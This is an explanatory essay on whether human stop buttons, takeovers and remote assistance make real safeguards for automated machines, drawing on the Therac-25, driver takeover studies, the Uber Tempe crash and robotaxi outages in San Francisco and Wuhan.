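The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Its software was conventional, not AI. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that the computer in the company's earlier machines only added convenience to hardware that could work safely alone. The Therac-20, for example, had mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a dangerous combination of settings, and independent circuits to monitor its beam. On the Therac-25, the company replaced many of these protections with software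 checks.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current, and a turntable had to move a metal target and filter into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, this stronger beam could reach the patient at nearly full strength. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. The machine paused, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered far too little radiation. Simulations later suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died of complications five months later.

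A hardware interlock could have prevented an overdose that fast, but a stop button could not. The Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison, because its software had related faults and its interlocks prevented any injuries. Atomic Energy of Canada's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

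In the 30-year retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson writes that engineers still often replace hardware backups and interlocks with software, and often use software to control the ones they keep. Checking the robot cell's stop therefore means tracing the wires as well as looking for a red button, because a button that only sends a message to the robot's main controller still depends on software.

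#### Easy restarts

The Tyler accident also shows the danger of an easy restart. After a pause, the Therac-25's operator could resume treatment by pressing one key, and could do this up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Pauses were common and had never hurt anyone there, so the operator pressed the key. By then the patient was trying to get up, and felt a second shock. The operator was outside the shielded room and couldn't tell, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. If the machine had required a full reset, somebody might have gone in to look.

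#### Bypassed safeguards

Workers also disable protection themselves. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey by the insurers' research institute of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, and permanently on 10 per cent. These are estimates from volunteers who answered a questionnaire about bypassing, not inspection results, so the true share could be quite different. They also concern guards and sensors more than stop buttons. Of the respondents, 25.7 per cent knew of an accident that bypassing had caused. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

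The reasons for bypassing are mostly practical. Respondents named troubleshooting most often, followed by setting up and repairs, when a worker needs to see the machine move with the gate open. About half knew of a case in which a manager was aware of the bypass. Where managers tolerated it, an estimated 33 per cent of machines were affected, against 22.9 per cent elsewhere. An AI-guided cell that keeps stopping for awkwardly shaped castings would give its workers more of these practical reasons. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise the motive for bypassing. For the robot cell, that might mean adding a slow mode that lets a fitter watch the gripper safely.

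Manufacturers sometimes ship equipment with a bypass. Aerotech's drive may come with a small circuit board that keeps both safety channels permanently live, so the drive can run without any stop circuit. Unless an installer removes the board, the stop button will have no effect on the drive's torque. In the German survey, 21.3 per cent of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff bypass safeguards, typically during installation and test runs.

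#### Neighbouring machines and wireless buttons

A stop can work as designed and still halt too much or too little machinery. ISO calls the section that a button stops its span of control. OSHA warns that the areas two robots can reach may overlap, so one robot could hit a worker who is attending to the other. If the cell's button stops only the arm with the casting, the conveyor and the next arm keep moving. Stopping the whole hall would be safer for the worker, but every press would interrupt all the work there, and people might hesitate to use the button. The span of control should usually cover everything that can reach a person at that spot, and its boundary should be clearly marked.

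Wireless stop buttons help when the fixed one is out of reach or the machine itself is moving. The machine should stop automatically when the signal drops out, as European Union rules require of remote-controlled mobile machinery, so that a flat battery doesn't just disable the button. This causes needless stops whenever the signal fades, which gives workers another reason to bypass the safeguard. If a building has several identical handsets, someone may also pick up the wrong one.

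Restarting a machine remotely is riskier than stopping it remotely, because a worker may be in a blind spot. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* describes a new system from the Japanese company IDEC that accepts remote stop commands but requires a manual reset before the machine can restart.

#### Missing tests

A stop button that nobody presses can fail without anyone knowing. In the two-channel example, skipping the yearly test for five years raises the average probability of failure nearly sixfold, from 0.00046 to 0.0027. Aerotech requires a manual test of its circuit once a year for performance level d. For level e, it requires a test every three months or every day, depending on the circuit's design. Daily testing is easy when each shift starts with a press of the button, but it is unlikely to happen if it means halting a production line.

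Safety settings need checking too, because a changed speed limit or boundary can't be seen from the outside. OSHA suggests comparing checksums, which are short codes that a controller calculates from its safety settings. If the code differs from the one on record, the settings have changed since the last inspection.

#### Intrusion into safety controllers

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them with malware known as Triton. The controllers were meant to shut the plant down if the ordinary controls failed, so anyone who controlled them could have removed that protection while everything looked normal. The attack was discovered because a check between redundant processors failed, and the controllers shut the plant down. The controllers had a key switch to block program changes, but staff had left it in the position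 that allows them.

Triton shows that a separate safety controller isn't fully independent if people can reprogram it over a network. According to Automation World, companies are increasingly linking safety systems to their wider networks. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 restricts remote access by default, but only to prevent someone from starting a machine while a person they can't see is in the danger zone. It leaves security to other documents. An intruder who gets into a safety PLC can't reprogram a pair of contacts that cut the motor's supply directly. That is a good reason to keep one hard-wired stop on a dangerous machine, even where a safety PLC handles everything else.

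## Can a person notice the fault and act in time?

A stop button with its own wires to the motor does nothing until somebody presses it. That person first has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and move a hand or foot. Then the machine has to respond. Each step takes time, and the machine keeps running in the meantime.

Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry that its driver-assistance software has missed. Suppose that the driver takes 1 second to notice that the car isn't slowing, 0.5 to understand that it isn't going to, 0.3 to decide to brake and 0.5 to move a foot to the pedal, and that the brakes take 0.2 to build up pressure. That adds up to 2.5 seconds, so the car covers 75 metres before it begins to brake. The whole stopping distance is

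D = v(t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅) + v²/2a

where v is the speed, the five times are those of the five steps, and a is the deceleration. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the second term is 64 metres and the total is 139. If a driver who would have stopped just short of the lorry brakes one second later, the car hits it at about 74 km/h.

The step times are invented, and real steps can overlap. For example, a driver may lift a foot before understanding what is wrong. The time taken to notice the fault varies the most. It can be a fraction of a second if a loud alarm sounds, but a person who is looking elsewhere may never notice.

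### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder for operators to notice a fault and act in time. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rare and difficult cases to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

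Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects back and forth. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only been watching may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when the process is already going wrong. The operator also needs a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but someone who has to act within a minute of an alarm doesn't have that time.

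Early vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to detect faults, but someone must still notice if the alarm breaks. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a sewage pump slowly clogs, a controller can keep the water near its normal level by running the pump harder. The level will climb only after the pump reaches full speed. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better ones, since the operator has no good standard to judge them by.

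Bainbridge's paper relies mostly on reasoning and contains few measurements. The contrast between experts and novices shows that skill matters, but Bainbridge assumed rather than measured how quickly experts lose their skill without practice. A driver watching a moving road may also stay alert longer than someone watching gauges. Later experiments have tested parts of the argument, mostly with drivers.

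### When the car asks for help

Most of these experiments test the easier case, in which the car signals the driver to take over. In a car with Level 2 automation, the software steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. Takeover time is usually measured from that signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

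*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. In experiments that compared short and long warnings, drivers given the longer warning took 1.35 seconds longer on average, so takeover time partly measures how quickly people choose to act. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car.

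Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds for drivers taking over control. Researchers often use 7 seconds for distracted drivers, but one of the studies that tested it found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them. In ten studies that allowed the comparison, the recommended warning was on average 6 seconds longer than the time drivers took to take over. Drivers need that margin to work out what is happening and to steer or brake without overreacting. But they may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm.

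People seem to respond faster on real roads. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from carmakers' records of 1,143 takeovers, though these may well have been test drivers who were already watching. A driver can also respond quickly without having recovered full awareness. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite road research in which drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the levels of manual driving.

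The danger can also keep growing after the driver has taken control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in everyday traffic and examined 6,206 in which the driver simply stayed in lane or kept following the car ahead. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing on the one in front when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of those 2,031 cases, time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average low point came about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual control.

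These figures show that an experiment misses part of the danger if it stops timing when the driver first touches the brake. They don't show that the drivers made matters worse, because a closing gap keeps closing until somebody brakes hard enough, and nobody knows what the software would have done.

More encouragingly, Wang and Zhou also found that in 65.6 per cent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the assistance disengaged, so many drivers were intervening on their own initiative. However, the data include only takeovers that happened, so they omit cases where a driver should have intervened but didn't.

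### When the car gives no warning

The driver's task is harder when the software can no longer handle the situation but doesn't detect this, because it gives no alert and the driver has to notice the problem unaided. Hussain, Large and Harvey and other researchers call this a silent failure.

In one simulator experiment, 48 drivers each practised one silent failure, then faced up to six in a single drive. The hazard, or a clue to it, was in view for at least 8 seconds. Some drivers also had a display of what the software had detected. In 32 of the 218 cases analysed, or about 15 per cent, the driver didn't take over at all.

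Drivers in ordinary traffic would probably do worse, because they don't expect a fault every few minutes. Participants in the experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) had even more reason to expect one. The software steered towards a possible collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the researchers told participants in advance that the system might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene. Researchers can't wait months for a fault to occur naturally, so they have to cause faults more often, but these results come from people who were expecting something to go wrong.

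Drivers may not realise they are unready. In an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia, drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than those driving by hand, yet overestimated their awareness and readiness (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*).

Experts can do much better, at least for an hour or so. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors through Dutch traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. The assessors took control when the car asked them to, and another 43 times without being asked, often because they foresaw a conflict. They were also thinking aloud with an experimenter beside them, which helps a driver stay attentive but isn't how most people drive.

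### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit had fitted with its own software. One safety driver sat at the wheel, with instructions to watch the road, keep both hands close to the wheel and hold a foot over the brake. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence, in seconds before impact:

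- **5.6:** Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 1.5:** The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each change the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.
- **1.2:** The software recognised that a collision was imminent. Its design then held back braking for one second, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and gave the driver no alert.
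- **0.2:** The second ended. Because the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the software planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert.
- **0.02:** The driver turned the wheel.

The car struck the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. The car's automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

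The safety driver was streaming a video on a phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the vehicle was moving. The last glance lasted from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking, and concluded that this would likely have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. "Likely" seems right, because the average takeover time in experiments falls within that range but slower drivers take longer.

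The investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safeguards against inattention among the contributing factors. The driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing cameras. The NTSB describes this kind of inattention as a typical effect of automation and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This fits Bainbridge's argument, although the people in the vigilance experiments were highly motivated to watch, while this driver chose to stream a video.

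Uber had made the driver the main safeguard in an emergency but designed the software to give no alert for most of the emergency. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for most people to react. An alert when the software first had trouble classifying the object it was tracking might have helped, but such alerts would also have caused many false alarms.

### What the driving rules require

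Three UN regulations cover driver assistance and automated lane keeping in Europe, Japan and other places that apply them. All three let the driver overrule the software. They differ more in their requirements for checking that the driver is able to do so.

UN Regulation No. 79, on steering, requires that a driver be able to override lane keeping with no more than 50 newtons of force on the wheel, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. If the driver lets go, the system must give a visual warning within 15 seconds and an audible one within 30, then switch off within another 30 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car can travel 450 metres before the visual warning is due. The system is only required to check for hands on the wheel, so a driver could satisfy it with one hand while looking at a phone in the other.

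UN Regulation No. 171 covers newer Level 2 systems that assist with both steering and speed. The driver remains responsible and can override them by steering or braking. These systems must monitor where the driver is looking and prompt a driver who has looked away for about five seconds. Had Uber's car followed that rule, it would have prompted the driver during the last glance away about a second before impact. But earlier in the trip the driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, and prompting the driver then and reporting it to a supervisor might have ended the habit. Hussain and colleagues note that recent rules are beginning to relax the requirement to keep hands on the wheel at Level 2, which makes eye monitoring more important.

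UN Regulation No. 157 governs Level 3 automated lane keeping. Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that it allows these systems only on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists, originally at up to 60 km/h and since a 2022 amendment at up to 130 km/h. A driver overrides the system by steering with deliberate force or braking harder than it does, but the system may weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision. The system must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over.

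A Level 3 system must normally wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop the car by itself. Ten seconds is within the range that Liang and colleagues found in the literature, and if the driver sleeps through the request, the car still stops. The regulation therefore doesn't depend on the driver when the system detects a problem. In a silent failure the system makes no request, and it would be unreasonable to expect a driver to step in when the rules allow them to look away.

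### Operators with an AI adviser

Control rooms usually allow more time, and the AI there is more likely to advise than to act. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed assistant that would recommend ways to relieve overloaded power lines. It uses the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes, and shifting generation elsewhere takes 12, the engineer has 8 minutes to decide. Grid engineers normally test their options by simulation, but if simulating the AI's proposal takes 10 minutes, the engineer has to accept or reject it unchecked.

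In a 1993 laboratory study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, whose work the NTSB cites, had people do other tasks while automation monitored a set of gauges for faults. The participants missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did much better when watching the gauges was their only task. A control-room operator with several screens and a telephone is closer to the situation of the participants who had other tasks.

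In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested how 24 engineering students used diagnostic advice while running a simulated process plant. A software aid diagnosed faults correctly for a while and then gave a wrong diagnosis. The students generally checked less than they should have, and those who followed the wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Students with a few hours' training are a poor substitute for experienced operators, who may know their plant better but have also had years to learn to trust it.

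Operators also overrule automation that is working. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless a manager was present. She also cites a 1980 experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Overruling correct recommendations can outweigh the benefit of oversight. Suppose that an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and that the operator catches 8 of those but also overrules 5 per cent of the correct ones. The operator has prevented 8 errors and introduced about 50. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does, but a company that reports only the 8 catches leaves out the needless overrides. None of these experiments reports all three figures (good overrides, missed errors and needless overrides)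 for professional operators with a modern AI adviser, so the numbers for a real control room are largely guesswork.

### How much the remedies help

For requested takeovers, researchers have measured several remedies. The distances below are for a car at 30 metres per second.

| Change | Average saving in takeover time | Distance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | 1.41 seconds | 42 metres |
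| No handheld device | 1.33 seconds | 40 metres |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second | 30 metres |
| Any alert instead of none | 0.58 seconds | 17 metres |
| Head-up display | about 0.4 seconds | 12 metres |

The first four rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the top one is based on five or fewer studies. The last row is the 2.72-second average reduced by 14.8 per cent, a reduction reported in *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*. That review, of 51 studies, estimates the effect of an alert at 64.7 per cent, about three times Zhang and colleagues' estimate. Both analyses found that alerts help, but an alert can only help when the machine, or a separate monitor, has detected the problem.

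Even a little practice seems to help, since one earlier takeover saved a full second. But the second takeover usually came in the same session or soon after, so this is little evidence about drivers who last practised months earlier. Drills that include failures also change where people look. DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, reports an experiment in which drivers spent 35 per cent of their time monitoring the driving before any fault, about 44 per cent after a false alarm and 54 per cent after a silent error. Even after a silent error, they spent nearly half their time attending to something else. In the 2008 plant simulation, students who had met failures of the aid during training checked its advice more carefully, but still not fully.

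Spain's AI agency has suggested introducing deliberate errors to test whether users trust a system too much. Bainbridge thought artificially raising a computer's failure rate was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Simulators avoid most of that problem, as long as everybody knows which failures are exercises.

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. This makes sense, but Bainbridge did not measure how much skill a given number of minutes per shift would preserve. Control of the plant would also be somewhat worse during those minutes. At the sewage station, a technician could run the pumps by hand for half an hour on a dry day each month, when a mistake would do little harm.

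There is less evidence for attention monitoring than its popularity suggests. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor within seconds of the driver looking away from the road. It also put a second person back in each car and limited time at the wheel to four hours a shift. The NTSB approved of these changes but had no measurement of their effect. Cameras can also miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

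### When a human stop counts as protection

A working stop button is only a nominal safeguard if nobody can realistically press it in time. Checking this means comparing the time available, from when a person could first notice the fault to the last moment when acting still helps, with the time a slow person needs. The comparison uses a slow person because an average would hide the people most likely to fail. Wang and Zhou cite tests without time pressure in which takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

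At the pumping station, an hour may pass between a high-level alarm and a flood. An on-call technician who has practised running the pumps by hand therefore counts as a safeguard, provided that the alarm is independent of the AI.

The worker beside the packing robot has much less time to act, but can feel the robot catch a sleeve without watching a screen. Pressing the stop button can limit an injury and sometimes prevent one.

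The driver of an assisted car at motorway speed is a poor safeguard against silent failures. Even the usual assumption that a plant operator will fail on 1 demand in 10 depends on an alarm and regular practice. Drivers in the simulator missed about 15 per cent of silent failures, even though they had rehearsed and the faults came every few minutes. An engineer would need better evidence than this to count on that driver for even a tenfold reduction in risk. Bainbridge argued that when a failure develops within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs, and that if this is impossible and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the machine.

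## Does the remote link hold in an emergency?

Like a driver, a remote assistant has to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do, and can't do any of this without a working connection to the machine. The connection usually works, but a blackout, flood or earthquake can break it just as hundreds of machines begin to need help.

### What a remote command needs

Suppose that a driverless taxi has stopped across the exit of a fire station, and a remote assistant wants to move it. Six things have to be in order:

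- **Power** at the car, the mobile masts and the company's own sites. Masts often have batteries, but many last only a few hours.
- **Radio coverage** where the car is, which may be a tunnel or an underground car park.
- **A network** with spare capacity, at a time when everybody nearby may be using a phone.
- **The company's online service**, including its servers and the assistant's login.
- **A person** who is free to answer and can tell what is happening in that street.
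- **A vehicle able to obey**, with charge in its battery, working software and room to move.

Companies usually describe a link by its availability, the share of the year for which it works. This figure can be misleading because outages may be concentrated in emergencies. A link that is down for 9 hours a year has an availability of 99.9 per cent. If emergencies came at random, it would be down in about one in a thousand of them. But suppose the city has 20 hours a year of blackouts, floods and severe storms, and 8 of the 9 hours of lost contact fall within them. The link is then down for 40 per cent of those 20 hours, though its availability is still 99.9 per cent. These are example values, but the pattern is likely wherever the same event causes both the emergency and the outage.

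### A queue on a perfect network

Remote help can also run out when all the equipment is working. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 50 assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together, the assistants can answer 100 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour on an ordinary day, about 17 arrive each minute, and most of the assistants are idle.

If all 1,000 cars send a request at once, the last one gets its answer after

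1,000 × 30 / 50 = 600 seconds

or ten minutes. The average car waits about five. That may be tolerable once, but in a blackout the requests keep coming. Suppose that each car, once it has its answer, drives for five minutes before it reaches another junction that it needs help with. The assistants still answer 100 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets one answer every ten minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving and the other five waiting. At any moment, about half the fleet is standing still at junctions.

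Doubling the staff to 100 would nearly eliminate this queue, but those people would have little to do on most days. Changing the software so that each car needs help only once every 25 minutes would also eliminate it, without adding to the original 50 assistants. A company preparing for a blackout should therefore try to reduce requests before hiring more people.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it adopted these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals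 that day.

Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's driverless passenger services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some of them because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above the usual volume, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at dark junctions until somebody answered. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots.

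Nine minutes earlier, the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had texted Waymo's chief executive about a car that was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo later told the city that it had not paused the service at once because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, and PG&E's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic.

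#### Vehicles or stoppages

The city's figures for stalled cars are too high. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) repeats the number. Waymo's filing shows that this figure is for stops rather than cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so some cars must have stopped more than once. The filing doesn't give the number of different cars that stopped, but it can't exceed 829.

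The stoppages also had various causes. The state's definition covers a car that can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its count may include cars that were only waiting in traffic. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo at first said the figure was confidential, then released it three weeks later. It still declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, which would measure the harm better than either count.

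#### What happened to the emergency services

City officials described the effects at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that the emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge that had delayed its remote assistants, so the hotline was little use as a backup. The mayor reached Waymo's executives almost immediately, but fire crews don't have the executives' phone numbers.

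People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62, and that first responders had moved cars two other times. The deputy fire chief said that crews can't always reach Waymo by phone, and that even when they get through, remote staff sometimes can't move the car. A firefighter then has to leave the emergency and deal with the car in person. The city and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars.

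Waymo said it was short of people rather than radio signal. Its roughly 70 assistants worked from Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and one city supervisor objected to relying on people in the Philippines during a local emergency. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference. That is plausible, since a message crosses the Pacific in a fraction of a second and the delays lasted minutes. The number of assistants mattered more, as did a design that made so many cars need help at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop when they are unsure. Stopping is sensible for one car, but that evening hundreds of cars were unsure for the same reason.

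### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

Waymo's main change was to reduce how often its cars need remote help. It can now mark a region as without power, so that cars there treat dark signals as the result of an outage. The cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its director of product management said (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents and trained its hotline dispatchers, but it did not tell the city how many staff it had added.

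Marking the region should work much better than hiring a few more assistants, for the reason given in the queue example. But it also means that no assistant will be checking whether a car is about to enter a busy junction at the wrong moment. And somebody at the company has to recognise the blackout and mark the right area.

The fleet's later troubles in 2026 did not test this change, because none of them was a large blackout. On 4 July, Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes as crowds left a fireworks show in San Francisco. More than 30 were stuck in a parking area, and others trapped the city's shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours, according to Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026). Waymo blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures. The Next Web's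 *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several cars ran out of charge while they idled, and crews had to tow them. Remote assistants could not have moved those cars, because they lacked the last item on the list, a vehicle able to carry out a command.

In November, Waymo withdrew its cars earlier. It had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast when heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco area on 18 November, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car had blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Five days later, Waymo paused the service before the storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

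This is a real improvement on December 2025, and probably the best thing a fleet company can do about a storm, but it depends on a forecast. An earthquake would give no time to bring the cars in, and could cut the power, damage the network and block the roads within a minute.

### The Wuhan failure

On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video that the failure had affected at least 100 cars.

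#### What the police said

Police blamed the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan on a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation. They reported no injuries and said passengers had been able to get out safely. However, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), an officer said in a video that the doors opened but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Videos online showed that other vehicles had hit some of the taxis from behind.

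#### What passengers said

City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* includes an account from a passenger named Lu, who was stuck for nearly two hours on an elevated ring road with lorries passing on both sides. Lu called the number on the rear-seat screen repeatedly, and each time the system hung up. A separate hotline promised to send a specialist, but nobody had come almost an hour later. Lu then called the police, who arrived at about 11 p.m. with an Apollo Go driver.

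The other passenger, Zhou, had a similar experience. The car reported a problem, advised against opening the door and then stopped on an elevated road. Customer service took a long time to answer and promised to send a specialist, who had not arrived an hour and a half later. Passing traffic police rescued Zhou.

A second interview, apparently with the same Lu, gives a different account of the emergency button. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Lu said the car pulled off the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. The button may have failed at first and worked later in the same two hours, which would explain the difference. In either case, the button depended on somebody or something outside the car, and it did not work when Lu first needed it.

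#### What nobody has confirmed

About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Because so many cars had stopped together, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought they had more likely lost contact with the company's servers than had a fault in their driving software. This is a reasonable guess, but a faulty update or an expired security certificate could also stop a hundred cars at once, even if the network was working.

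If Zhu is right, the taxis stopped when they lost supervision, as European rules require driverless forklifts to do, but they stopped in the middle of traffic.

By 24 July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Other companies therefore can't check whether their own cars have the same weakness.

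The authorities acted without publishing an explanation. In April they stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, asked cities to review their fleets and suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars or expand to new cities during the pause, but Baidu's rivals kept running their existing services. The review ended in late June, and permits gradually resumed in some cities. Wuhan residents began to see Baidu's Apollo Go cars again in early July, some with safety drivers. The government also proposed a road safety law with specific duties for driverless vehicles and their makers, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026).

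### The power to move a stopped car

Both failures are evidence against relying on remote supervision alone, but weak evidence for giving passengers a stop button. The cars had already stopped, so another stop button would not have helped Lu or the ambulance in San Francisco. People at the scene needed a quick way to move the cars and didn't have one.

A fleet can have too few people available to answer its cars even when the cars still work, as happened in San Francisco. Almost all of those cars drove on once they got an answer or the traffic cleared, so a car allowed to proceed cautiously without an answer might not have stopped for long. The Wuhan incident shows that the emergency call can fail at the same time as the car. If the cars had lost contact with the servers, a call over the same connection would have been unreliable too.

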